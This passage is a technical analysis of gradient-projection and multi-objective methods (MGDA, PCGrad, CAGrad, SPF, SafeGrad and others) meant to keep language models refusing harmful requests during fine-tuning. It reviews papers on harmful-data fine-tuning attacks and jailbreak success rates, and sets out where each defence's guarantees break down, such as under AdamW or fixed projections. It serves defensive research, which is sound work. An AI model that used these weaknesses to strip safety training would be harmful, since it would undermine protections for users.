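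Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, found that MGDA severely neglected the main task when they trained an image classifier with two auxiliary losses. With 500 labelled images, test accuracy was 67.1% with ordinary weighting, 67.5% with PCGrad and 49.3% with MGDA. Dividing each gradient by its length before applying MGDA removes the preference for the shorter one. With two gradients, α is then always one half, which gives the original safety gradient a weight of ‖g_task‖/‖g_safety‖ relative to the task gradient. LibMTL, a library for multi-task learning, can normalise gradients for MGDA but does not do so by default.

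Batch noise also distorts MGDA's weights, because it lengthens the measured gradients. Suppose the full-dataset gradients for task and safety both have a squared length of 10, and noise adds 90 to the squared length of the task gradient and 30 to that of the safety gradient. If the measured gradients are perpendicular, MGDA weights them in inverse proportion to their squared lengths, so safety gets 100/40 = 2.5 times the task's weight. Quadrupling the safety batch size cuts the noise term for safety to 7.5 and raises the ratio to 100/17.5 ≈ 5.7, although neither objective has changed.

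### Searching near the average gradient

CAGrad, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, looks for a compromise between MGDA and ordinary training. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches nearby for the update d with the best worst-case improvement:

maximise the smaller of ⟨g_task, d⟩ and ⟨g_safety, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The setting c controls how far the update may depart from the average gradient, g₀. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows without limit, its direction approaches that of MGDA, which can be described as the same worst-case search centred on zero. The solution always equals g₀ plus a multiple of some weighted average of the gradients, so the algorithm only has to find the weights in that average instead of searching over billions of parameters.

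In the example, g₀ is (1.5, 1), with a length of 1.80. At c = 0.5, the update can be up to 0.90 away from g₀. Safety has the worse outcome throughout this region, so CAGrad moves the full distance along the safety gradient and reaches about (0.86, 1.64). A step against this update lowers the task loss by 5.09η and the safety loss by 0.77η. At c = 0.1, the region is too small to resolve the conflict, and the update, (1.37, 1.13), raises the safety loss by about 0.25η. CAGrad lowers both losses in this example only if c is above about 0.2.

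Liu and colleagues prove that, for c below 1 and suitably smooth losses, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss. Training with equal fixed weights has the same objective, though CAGrad may take a better path or end at a different stationary point when there are several. A developer who wants a different trade-off can replace the average with another objective, such as a weighted sum that counts safety three times as much as the task, but must then choose both c and the weight.

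### The updates as weighted sums

Every update so far is a sum of positive multiples of the two original gradients. One-sided projection adds 1.5 times the safety gradient to the task gradient. PCGrad adds 2.5 times the safety gradient to about 1.18 (1 + 3/17) times the task gradient, a safety-to-task ratio of 2.125. MGDA multiplies the safety gradient by 0.8 and the task gradient by 0.2, a ratio of 4.

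| Method | Update | Safety-to-task weight | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 2) | 1 | −14η | +η |
| One-sided projection | (2.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | −12.5η | 0 |
| PCGrad | (2.21, 3.68) | 2.125 | −12.5η | −1.47η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.86, 1.64) | 2.27 | −5.09η | −0.77η |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 4 | −η | −η |

The size of each change depends partly on the length of the update, which the learning rate can compensate for. The weight determines the update's direction. For example, a fixed weight of 4 gives (0, 5), which points the same way as MGDA's update but is five times as long.

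One-sided projection without an added safety gradient gives a safety weight of 1.5, the lower end of the suitable range of 1.5 to 5.67. The PCGrad and MGDA weights fall on opposite sides of the range's geometric mean, 2.92. Whenever two gradients conflict, the product of these two weights is ‖g_task‖²/‖g_safety‖², so they are equally far from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale. PCGrad favours the longer gradient and MGDA the shorter. If the gradients have equal length, both methods give a weight of 1 and move in the same direction as the plain sum. How far their directions differ from that of an equally weighted sum therefore depends on the difference in gradient length as well as the angle.

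The advantage over a fixed weight appears when the gradients' lengths change during training. The next table repeats the calculation twice, once with the task gradient at a quarter of its original length and once with only the safety gradient halved.

| Situation | Weights that lower both losses | One-sided projection | PCGrad | CAGrad, c = 0.5 | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradients | 1.5 to 5.67 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 2.27 | 4 |
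| Task gradient at a quarter | 0.375 to 1.42 | 0.375 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Safety gradient halved | 3 to 11.3 | 3 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 9.25 |

No fixed weight lowers both losses in both of the changed situations, because one requires a weight below 1.42 and the other a weight above 3. PCGrad and MGDA adjust the weight automatically, which is the clearest mathematical argument for correcting the update, but they adjust it based on the gradients, not on how safe the model is. When the task gradient shrinks because the model has nearly learned the task, all four methods reduce the relative weight on safety. A developer might prefer to increase it, since little is left to gain on the task.

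At the small cosines that Yi and colleagues measured, the range of suitable weights is wide and less adjustment is needed. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.16, one-sided projection is equivalent to using a safety weight of 0.16, and it shortens the task gradient by only 1.3%. Because the suitable weights also depend on the gradients' lengths, experiments on gradient conflict should report both the lengths and the cosine.

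The equivalence with a single weight holds when a method projects the whole parameter gradient against one safety gradient. If the method instead projects each parameter matrix separately, every matrix gets its own weight, which one global weight can't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' method protects several directions at once, and removing them from the task gradient generally leaves an update that is not a combination of the task and safety gradients. An optimiser such as AdamW can also change the direction of the corrected update.

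### What changing weights can reach

Training with a fixed weight w stops where g_task + w·g_safety = 0, while MGDA stops at any Pareto-stationary point. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that MGDA can stop at every point where training on the plain sum can, and possibly at others. But at any Pareto-stationary point where neither gradient is zero, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the weighted gradient is also zero for a fixed weight equal to the task gradient's length divided by the safety gradient's. MGDA and fixed-weight training differ in whether they settle at such a point or move away from it.

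A concave trade-off curve shows the difference. Suppose the best achievable pairs of losses lie on a quarter circle:

L_task = sin φ, L_safety = cos φ, with φ between 0° and 90°

Both losses are 0.71 in the middle. With w = 1, the weighted sum is 1.41 there and 1 at either end, so the middle is a maximum along the curve. If training starts in the middle with a weight of 1.01, it moves to the end where the safety loss is 0 and the task loss is 1. With a weight of 0.99, it moves to the other end. No fixed weight makes training settle in between. A curve of this shape could explain a narrow range of useful weights, such as the one Zhang and colleagues found for mathematics, although other explanations are possible.

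The two gradients are opposite everywhere along this curve, so MGDA stays wherever it starts, whether or not that is the balanced point. Minimising the task loss subject to a limit of 0.71 on the safety loss would select the balanced point directly, without projection. Neither a fixed weight nor MGDA can do this on a concave curve.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved when fixed loss weights miss Pareto-optimal points in a simple class of linear networks. These networks compress each input into a few shared features, and each task uses its own output weights to turn those features into a prediction. All the tasks use the same inputs and squared-error losses. The tasks compete only when there are fewer features than tasks. Otherwise, the model can reach the best possible linear prediction for every task at once, so the trade-off curve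 is a single point that any positive loss weights reach.

Hu and colleagues analysed competition between tasks in two cases, one where the tasks share a single feature and one where they share one feature fewer than the number of tasks. In the single-feature case, the best possible predictions for each task form a vector. Fixed weights can reach every Pareto-optimal point if flipping the signs of some of these vectors can leave no two with a negative inner product. Flipping signs is harmless because a task's output weight can negate the feature. If no choice of signs works, some balanced points lie in valleys where several curved surfaces of achievable results meet, and no fixed weights reach them. The proof that these points are unreachable assumes that the set of Pareto-optimal points is connected and that the relevant meeting point is not on its edge, but neither assumption is needed for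 three tasks.

With two tasks, the condition always holds, because flipping one vector turns a negative inner product into a positive one. Geometrically, the pair of performance scores traces an ellipse as the shared feature rotates in the plane of the two prediction vectors, and an ellipse has no concave stretch on its outer side. With three tasks, each flip changes the signs of two of the three inner products, so if an odd number are negative, flipping can't make them all positive. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a fixed weight fails for one task loss and one safety loss. It becomes more relevant if developers treat refusing help with crimes, protecting private data and answering harmless questions as separate objectives.

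Hu and colleagues illustrated the three-task failure by training a small linear model with one shared feature to predict the torques of three robot arms. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the solutions clustered where the model did well on one or two arms. MGDA found a more balanced solution that no weighting had reached. This is strong evidence for that model, but the theory does not cover networks with non-linear layers or tasks with different inputs, and both apply to a language model trained on mathematics and refusals.

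Hu and colleagues also show that choosing at random between two trained models for each request fills in the concave parts of the curve. The average losses can then fall anywhere on the straight line between the two models' losses. This works poorly for safety, because someone who repeats a harmful request will eventually reach the less safe model.

Updates with fixed and changing weights can also follow different paths to the trade-off curve. Liu and colleagues compared methods from five starting points in a two-parameter problem with a steep valley. Plain averaging got stuck in two of the five runs, while PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad reached the Pareto-optimal set every time. MGDA and PCGrad ended at different points depending on where they started, so correcting the update helped them make progress but did not control which trade-off they reached.

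### Why a stopping point may be unsafe

With exact gradients and sufficiently small steps, MGDA never raises either training loss. If the starting model already refuses harmful requests, this helps preserve that behavior. But it doesn't guarantee that either loss will reach a given target. Suppose a developer needs a safety loss below 0.1, and training starts with a task loss of 2.0 and a safety loss of 0.8. MGDA may stop at a task loss of 1.2 and a safety loss of 0.5, because no small step from there lowers both. The safety loss is still five times the limit. Lowering it further requires accepting a higher task loss, at least temporarily, and MGDA has no rule for when to do so.

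*Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, Désidéri's earlier 2009 report on the method, treats this stopping point as the end of a cooperative phase in which every objective improves. The designer can then stop or continue with a competitive phase, in which the objectives trade off against each other. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* extends the convergence theory to weaker smoothness assumptions, which are more realistic for the Transformer networks used in language models. This makes it more plausible that MGDA gets close to a Pareto-stationary point in such networks, but it does not make the model at that point any safer.

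The safety loss may fall even as the model's behaviour gets worse on some requests, because the loss is an average. Suppose 95 of 100 safety examples have a loss of 0.05 and the other five, which the model answers instead of refusing, have a loss of 3. The average is 0.198. If training lowers the first group to 0.01 and raises the second to 3.2, the average falls to 0.170 even though the five failures have become worse. An update that follows the gradient of the average does not have to reduce the loss on those five requests.

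Some methods let the developer specify which trade-offs are acceptable. Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2024) point out in *PMGDA* that most methods based on MGDA ignore the user's preferences, and they add a function that measures how far the current losses are from a chosen region. When the losses are outside the region, the update reduces this distance while limiting the harm to each objective. Once they are inside, the method searches for a direction that improves every objective without changing the function to first order. A limit on the safety loss could define such a region. The developer would still have to choose the limit, as with a fixed weight, but could set it in terms of the loss and check it against measured refusals.

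## How long first-order protection of safety lasts

One-sided projection leaves the safety loss unchanged only to first order. Training steps have a finite size and a run takes hundreds or thousands of them, so the terms left out of the first-order estimate can add up, especially if the protected direction changes during training and the method keeps using the old one.

### How far the safety loss can drift

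Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this drift for their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). They assume that the safety loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most K times the distance the parameters move. For any movement Δ, this gives

L_safety(θ + Δ) ≤ L_safety(θ) + ⟨g_safety, Δ⟩ + (K/2)·‖Δ‖²

A projected step is Δ = −ηg′, where g′ is the projected task gradient. The inner product is zero because g′ is perpendicular to the safety gradient, which leaves

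increase in safety loss ≤ (K/2)·η²·‖g′‖²

In the running example, g′ is (2.5, 2.5) and its squared length is 12.5. With K = 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step can raise the safety loss by at most 0.00625, and 1,000 steps can raise it by at most 6.25. A rise of 6.25 in cross-entropy loss would cut the probability of a typical refusal token from 0.9 to about 0.002, so the limit guarantees very little over 1,000 steps. The actual drift may be far smaller, because K is the sharpest curvature in any direction and few steps will point exactly in that direction.

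Smaller steps help by lowering the limit. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, it falls to 0.625, even though the model can move the same distance.

Zhang and colleagues also show that, apart from batch noise, the safety loss drifts up by a total of at most Kη times the fall in the task loss. In the example, Kη is 0.1, so a drift of 6.25 would require the task loss to fall by 62.5. That can't happen in ordinary fine-tuning, since even a model that guesses uniformly among 128,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.8. If the task loss falls by 2, the limit on the drift is 0.2.

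The paper's formula understates how much noise weakens this result. The proof bounds the squared length of the full-dataset gradient, but each training step uses the batch gradient, which is usually longer. Correcting for the difference adds a term of up to Kη²Tσ²/2, where T is the number of steps and σ² is the variance of the batch gradient. If noise accounts for 10 of the 12.5 in the example, this term comes to 5 over 1,000 steps, and it grows with the number of steps regardless of progress on the task.

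### Estimated gradients and Adam

The limit also assumes that the projection removes the task gradient's entire component along the true safety gradient. SPF calculates the safety gradient from one example and protects only its strongest directions in each weight matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the part outside the top ten directions has 15% of the gradient's squared length, or about 39% of its length. If the task gradient consistently opposes this part, the safety loss has a first-order increase, which taking smaller steps over the same total distance does not reduce.

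The optimiser creates a larger gap between the theorem and the experiments. Zhang and colleagues derive the limit for plain gradient descent but train with AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. If the second parameter's gradients have recently been ten times as large as the first's, AdamW might scale the projected gradient (2.5, 2.5) to (2.5, 0.25). The inner product of this update with the safety gradient (−1, 1) is −2.25, so the conflict returns. The cosine is −0.63, which is worse than the −0.51 before projection.

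The opposite scaling, to (0.25, 2.5), would give an inner product of +2.25 and lower the safety loss. So with Adam, the protection may still hold, but it is no longer guaranteed. Projecting the scaled update instead of the gradient would restore the guarantee. In this example, removing the component of (2.5, 0.25) along the safety gradient (−1, 1) gives (1.375, 1.375), which is again perpendicular to the safety gradient and still lowers the task loss.

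Momentum causes a similar problem. With Zhang and colleagues' setting, half of each update (before scaling) comes from the gradients of earlier steps, which SPF projected against earlier safety gradients.

The experiments' learning rate of 0.00002 does not guarantee that the drift is negligible, even though the limit contains η², because Adam's scaling makes the length of a step depend much less on the length of the gradient. If all 8 billion parameters of a model moved by the full learning rate, the step would have a length of about 1.8. With K = 10, the limit on the rise in the safety loss would be 16 for that single step. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how safe the models in the experiments should be.

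### How curvature can turn training towards sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that starting perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety gives false reassurance. They measure safety by how far the model's answers on a set of safety prompts diverge from those of the starting model, which they assume to be ideal. (An appendix relaxes this assumption.) The Fisher matrix F describes how sharply this loss curves in each direction. Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

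- Only a few directions are sensitive. F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- The task gradient g starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. If P is the projection onto them, the length of Pg is at most ε.
- The curvature of the task loss turns the training path towards them. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, the length of F^(1/2)·P·H·g is at least γ.

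The third part comes from following the path a little further than the first-order estimate. Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous movement against the task gradient, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The movement is then

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t·g + (t²/2)·H·g + terms of order t³

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, but the second can. Movement in those directions grows with t², and the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so they conclude that the safety loss grows with t⁴.

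A model with two parameters, x and y, shows the mechanism. Suppose the safety loss is 5y², the task loss is x + 0.2xy, and training starts at (0, 0). The task gradient there is (1, 0), so y does not change at first. As training lowers x, the second entry of the task gradient, 0.2x, becomes negative, so y starts to rise. After time t, x is about −t and y is about 0.1t², so the safety loss is about 0.05t⁴. Doubling the training time from t = 0.5 to t = 1 therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16, from 0.003 to 0.05.

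### What is proved and what is tested

The proof that curvature can move an uncorrected path into sensitive directions is sound for short times, once t is large enough for the curvature term to outweigh any small initial overlap. The step from that result to the fourth-power law has a gap, because Springer and colleagues estimate the safety loss with an error of order t³, which for small t can be larger than the t⁴ term they want to establish. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴.

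The gap matters because the conclusion can fail even when all three parts of the condition hold. If the task loss stays the same but the safety loss becomes 5(y − 0.1x²)², the lowest safety loss lies along the curve y = 0.1x², which bends the same way as the training path. At t = 1 the safety loss is then about 0.000005 instead of 0.05. Another version of the result, in an appendix, allows the sensitive directions to rotate and adds a condition that excludes this case. The three-part condition alone therefore does not make damage inevitable, although Springer and colleagues claim that it does.

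Their experiments test the first part of the condition and one of its implications. To check that only a few directions are sensitive, they calculated gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions, and found that a few eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix dominated. But if each answer supplies one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues for any model. The steep decline among those eigenvalues is better evidence than the low rank, though repetitive answers on any subject might also produce such a decline.

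They also calculated an overlap score, which measures how far a completed fine-tuning run moved the weights in the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated harmful data and bad medical or financial advice from ordinary tasks. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

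A high overlap score does not show that curvature caused the movement, because a task gradient that overlaps the sensitive directions from the start would also produce a high score. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, the growth of the safety loss over time, or the effect of a projection defence. They say that calculating the curvature takes too much computation. However, calculating H·g takes only one extra gradient, at a point slightly further along g, although batch noise could make the result unreliable.

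Some of the paper's own results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning inevitably damages safety. Llama's average harmfulness rating was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems. Training all the weights raised the rating to 1.38 with the same problems and to 3.65 with 100 examples of bad medical advice.

### Fixed directions and re-estimated gradients

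Springer and colleagues extend their conclusion to defences that project updates away from sensitive directions, except those that continuously update the projection. The theorems do not support this, because they describe training without any projection. If a method removes the same sensitive directions from every update, the model never moves in those directions, regardless of how the task loss curves. A filter that checks the task gradient once and leaves later updates uncorrected is much closer to what the theorems cover.

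A fixed projection can also fail because the sensitive directions change as the model moves. Two versions of the two-parameter model separate the two problems. In the first, the task loss is x + 0.2xy and the safety loss is 5y². In the second, the task loss is x and the safety loss is 5(y − 0.1x²)², which has the curved valley. The table gives the approximate safety loss after 100 steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.

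| Correction | Curved task loss | Curved safety valley |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Always remove the y direction, which is the sensitive one at the start | 0 | 0.05 |
| Remove the current safety gradient whenever it conflicts | 0.000000002 | 0.000005 |

In the curved valley, the fixed projection gives no protection because it keeps y at zero while the safe value of y rises. A method that recalculates the safety gradient follows the valley closely. This is because the safety loss changes at the rate −⟨g_safety, g′⟩, which is always zero if the projection uses the exact current gradient. Drift then comes only from the finite size of the steps, which is why the limit that Zhang and colleagues derive shrinks with the learning rate.

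SPF and the method of Yi and colleagues both recalculate the safety gradient at every step, so they can correct for curvature if they estimate the gradient well enough. Near a safe starting model, a safety loss that measures divergence has a very small gradient, which noise can hide. Suppose that, in the first case, the method could not detect a safety gradient shorter than 0.1. Training would raise y to 0.01 before the correction began, and the safety loss would reach 0.0005, a hundredth of the uncorrected value. A moderately noisy estimate can therefore be good enough.

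Missing safety examples are a more serious weakness. If none of the safety examples depends on a particular sensitive direction, their gradient does not oppose movement along it. The drift that Springer and colleagues describe could then continue for behaviour that does depend on that direction, even while the measured safety loss stays flat.

### Step sizes that lower both losses

Holding the safety loss constant to first order leaves no margin for curvature. If an update d also has a positive inner product with a loss's gradient g, the smoothness inequality shows that a step of −ηd lowers that loss whenever

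η < 2⟨g, d⟩ / (K‖d‖²)

For one-sided projection, ⟨g_safety, d⟩ is zero, so no step size is guaranteed to lower the safety loss. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, choose an update that leaves a margin for both objectives. They work in reinforcement learning, where the objectives are a task reward and a measure of the risk of breaking a constraint later. When the gradients conflict, they project each away from the other, as PCGrad does, and then weight the results:

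d = (‖g_safety‖·g_task′ + ‖g_task‖·g_safety′) / (‖g_task‖ + ‖g_safety‖)

They prove that one step lowers both losses if the learning rate is below both 1/(2K_task) and 1/(2K_safety), where K_task and K_safety are the smoothness constants of the two losses. This condition does not depend on the gradients' lengths or the angle between them, as long as neither gradient is zero and they are not exactly opposite. As the gradients get closer to opposite, the update's inner products with them shrink, but the upper bound on its squared length shrinks in the same proportion. The improvement per step also shrinks, and when the gradients are almost exactly opposite, the method follows the safety gradient alone.

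In the running example, the update is about (0.42, 1.51). If both smoothness constants are 10, the condition holds for any learning rate below 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the safety loss by at least 0.0097 and the task loss by at least 0.031. One-sided projection could instead raise the safety loss by up to 0.00625.

The guarantee does not require projection. The update of Hao and colleagues points in the same direction as MGDA's update with normalised gradients, so its safety weight is ‖g_task‖/‖g_safety‖. In the running example this weight is 2.9, the geometric mean of the endpoints of the range of weights that lower both losses. A fixed weight can also have a finite-step guarantee while it stays inside that range. With a weight of 2 and K = 10, the safety loss falls for any learning rate below about 0.015. The advantage of Hao and colleagues' update over a fixed weight,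 like that of PCGrad and MGDA, is that its weight adapts as the gradients change.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, but the experiments estimate them from samples. Another theorem shows that training reaches nearly the lowest risk available within a limited region of parameters. It assumes that the risk gradient never becomes very small while the risk is still well above that minimum. Even that minimum may not be safe enough.

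Hao and colleagues tested the method on a braking problem and four simulated navigation tasks. In braking, the trained controller stopped safely from all 15 starting states, with an average objective value 1.05% above the optimum. In navigation, it broke a constraint in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes, averaged over five seeds, compared with 6.6% to 42.8% for an earlier method that gives projected gradients equal weights. The two methods also measure risk differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. Like language-model agents, these systems act in an environment, but their constraints are explicit formulas.

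## Experiments with gradient projection in supervised fine-tuning

The guarantees for gradient projection hold only for small steps and accurate gradients, so only experiments can show whether it preserves refusals through a whole training run. Five groups have tested this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written answers. Their methods differ mainly in which objective they protect when the gradients conflict.

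### Which gradient gives way

SafeGrad (Yi and colleagues) and SPF (Zhang and colleagues) protect safety, so they alter the task gradient when it conflicts with the safety gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, preserving a model's general ability during safety training, so its method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), alters the safety gradient. *NeuronGuard* picks one of the two gradients at random at each step where they conflict.

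The table applies these rules to the running example, where the task gradient is (4, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). For OGPSA, general ability takes the place of the task. The SPF row shows the simplest case, with one protected direction.

| Method | Altered gradient | Update | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Task | (2.5, 2.5) | −12.5η | 0 |
| SafeGrad, ρ = 1 | Task | (1.5, 3.5) | −9.5η | −2η |
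| OGPSA | Safety | (−0.29, 1.18) | 0 | −1.47η |
| NeuronGuard, half of the time | Task | (1.5, 3.5) | −9.5η | −2η |
| NeuronGuard, otherwise | Safety | (3.71, 2.18) | −17η | +1.53η |

SafeGrad adds the safety gradient to every update, so it can restore refusals that have already weakened. SPF does not add this gradient, so a conflicting step can at best leave safety unchanged. OGPSA still lowers the safety loss, but more slowly, and the model never learns safe behaviours that would require losing some of the protected ability.

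*NeuronGuard* claims that its rule always moves the two objectives in directions that do not oppose each other, but this is false when the rule projects the safety gradient. The unaltered task gradient still opposes the original safety gradient, so the safety loss can rise. On average, the update lies halfway between PCGrad's update and the plain sum of the two gradients. The problem is mild when the cosine between the gradients is small. At a cosine of −0.16, the safety loss would rise only if the task gradient were more than about six times as long as the safety gradient.

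### SafeGrad's two changes

Yi and colleagues considered a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, some of it harmful. In their standard test on Gemma-3-4B-IT, 5% to 25% of the 1,000 user examples are harmful, and each defence that needs safety examples gets 100. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answered unsafely.

| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
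|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean | 49.36 | 22.84 | 4.02 |

Mean accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.71% with SafeGrad, against 94.29% with ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in safety examples worked just as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data were harmful, but SafeGrad did much better at higher harmful shares. Its advantage also held for two other tasks and two other models, Llama-3-8B (mean harmful score 2.92%) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.78%). On school mathematics, SafeGrad was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (66.2% against 60.0%), perhaps because the safety loss also limits how much ten epochs on a small dataset can change the model.

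But SafeGrad changes two things at once. Besides projecting the task gradient, it replaces cross-entropy on written refusals with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. A comparison in the paper's section on computing costs partly separates them. Its figures match those for 20% harmful data:

- Mixing in safety examples gave a harmful score of 32.7%.
- Projection with cross-entropy on refusals gave 11.7%.
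- Projection with the KL loss gave 4.4%.

The KL loss appears to account for 7 points of the improvement. Another 21 points reflect both projection and a larger weight on the safety loss. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 user examples gives the safety loss about a tenth of the weight of the task loss, whereas SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and, with ρ = 1, gives the two losses equal weight before any projection.

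Projection then adds |cos|·‖g_task‖/‖g_safety‖ to the safety weight. With the cosine of −0.05 that Yi and colleagues measured at 25% harmful data, this is only 0.05 if the gradients are equally long, but 1 if the task gradient is 20 times as long. They do not report the lengths, so the 21 points could come mostly from projection or mostly from the tenfold increase in weight. Their main comparisons do not include a plain sum with ρ = 1 and the same safety batches, which would show which of the two it was.

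Raising ρ, the weight on the safety gradient, from 0.5 to 100 lowered SafeGrad's harmful score only from 4.4% to 3.4% and its accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%, so SafeGrad is insensitive to ρ over this range. At ρ = 100, projection adds little to the safety weight unless the safety gradient is extremely short, so the result also suggests that a heavily weighted KL loss might do nearly as well without projection. However, the safety gradient is extremely short early in training, because the KL loss starts at its minimum, and projection may matter most then.

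The choice of safety loss matters a great deal when safety examples are scarce. With ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, projection gave a harmful score of 4.6% with the KL loss but 31.5% with cross-entropy, which is worse than mixing in 100 refusals without projection. A model can quickly memorise ten written refusals, after which their gradient is close to zero and its direction is unreliable. The KL loss is harder to satisfy by memorising a few phrases because the model has to match the starting model's full output probabilities.

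### SPF and its single safety example

Given that result, it is surprising that Zhang and colleagues succeed with cross-entropy on one refusal. SPF works as follows at each step:

1. It computes the task gradient on a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient on one fixed example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a short refusal.
2. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, it applies the task gradient unchanged.
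3. If the inner product is negative, it splits both gradients into their weight matrices and finds the main directions of each safety matrix by singular value decomposition. About ten directions suffice.
4. It removes from each task matrix everything that lies along those directions: G = G_task − UUᵀG_task, where the columns of U are the directions.

The ten directions in U are on the output side of each layer, so removing them from the step stops it from changing the layer's output along them, whatever the input. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this blocks 40,960 of the 16.8 million dimensions, whereas SafeGrad blocks one dimension across all the trained parameters. The broader block may explain why one example is enough. Different harmful requests produce different inputs to a layer, but if refusals to all of them use similar output directions, protecting those directions for one request also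 protects them for the others.

The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, before training, after five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, and after five epochs with SPF.

| Training data and model | Before | Ordinary | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
| Harmful, Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| Harmful, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
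| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| Database queries, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Database queries, Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for Qwen after ordinary training on database queries is 27.0%. SPF barely reduced performance on the tasks. Llama's accuracy in mathematics rose from 76.7% to 84.7% with SPF and to 84.9% without it.

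As the theory predicts, each model fine-tuned on the harmful data stayed within half a point of its starting score. The test was short, at about ten steps, because the harmful dataset has 100 examples and training ran for five epochs in batches of 64.

The results on mathematics and database queries are more surprising, because Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8% even though SPF adds no safety gradient. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the second step of the algorithm, which applies a task gradient in full when it happens to agree with safety and removes the harmful part when it conflicts. As a result, they argue, random variation between batches gradually improves safety.

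A rough calculation shows that removing the part of each update that harms safety, while keeping any part that helps, could be enough to strengthen a model's refusals. Five epochs on 7,473 mathematics problems take about 585 steps. If the cosine between the task and safety gradients varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the method sets negative values to zero, the average is about 0.02. Over the whole run, that equals about 12 steps of the same length straight down the safety gradient. Ten steps on harmful data destroyed Mistral's refusals, so 12 steps in the safety direction may be enough to strengthen them. This explanation also fits the results on harmful data, where the gradients strongly conflict and few steps help safety.

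If this explanation is right, SPF indirectly trains on safety, and its single example does more than mark a region to avoid. One way to test this would be to project at every step, including steps where the gradients agree. If the explanation holds, the attack success rate should stay near its starting value.

Excessive refusal is another possible cause. A model that refuses more often will score better on harmful requests, but it may also refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues measure usefulness by accuracy on the trained task, MMLU, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. These tests would hardly reveal excessive refusal.

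Zhang and colleagues found that other defences fail when training runs longer. The best of these on harmful data restricts changes to the first few tokens of an answer, but Llama's attack success rate still rose from 4.6% after five epochs to 26.4% after twenty. With SPF, they report that the rate quickly approaches zero on all three kinds of data as training continues, while Llama's accuracy in mathematics stays above 84%. The ratchet could produce this result for mathematics and database queries. But the claim is hard to reconcile with their own table for harmful data, where Mistral still answers 24.0% of harmful requests after five epochs, and the ratchet doesn't explain why that rate would fall later.

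SPF also did well on prompts unlike its safety example. After training on database queries, Zhang and colleagues attacked the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the strongest, succeeded 96.9% of the time against the original Mistral and 33.6% against the SPF version. This is the paper's best evidence that the effect generalises. The result is surprising for a method that uses one refusal and never trains on it directly, and it needs an independent replication that includes harmless requests.

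### When the safety gradient gives way

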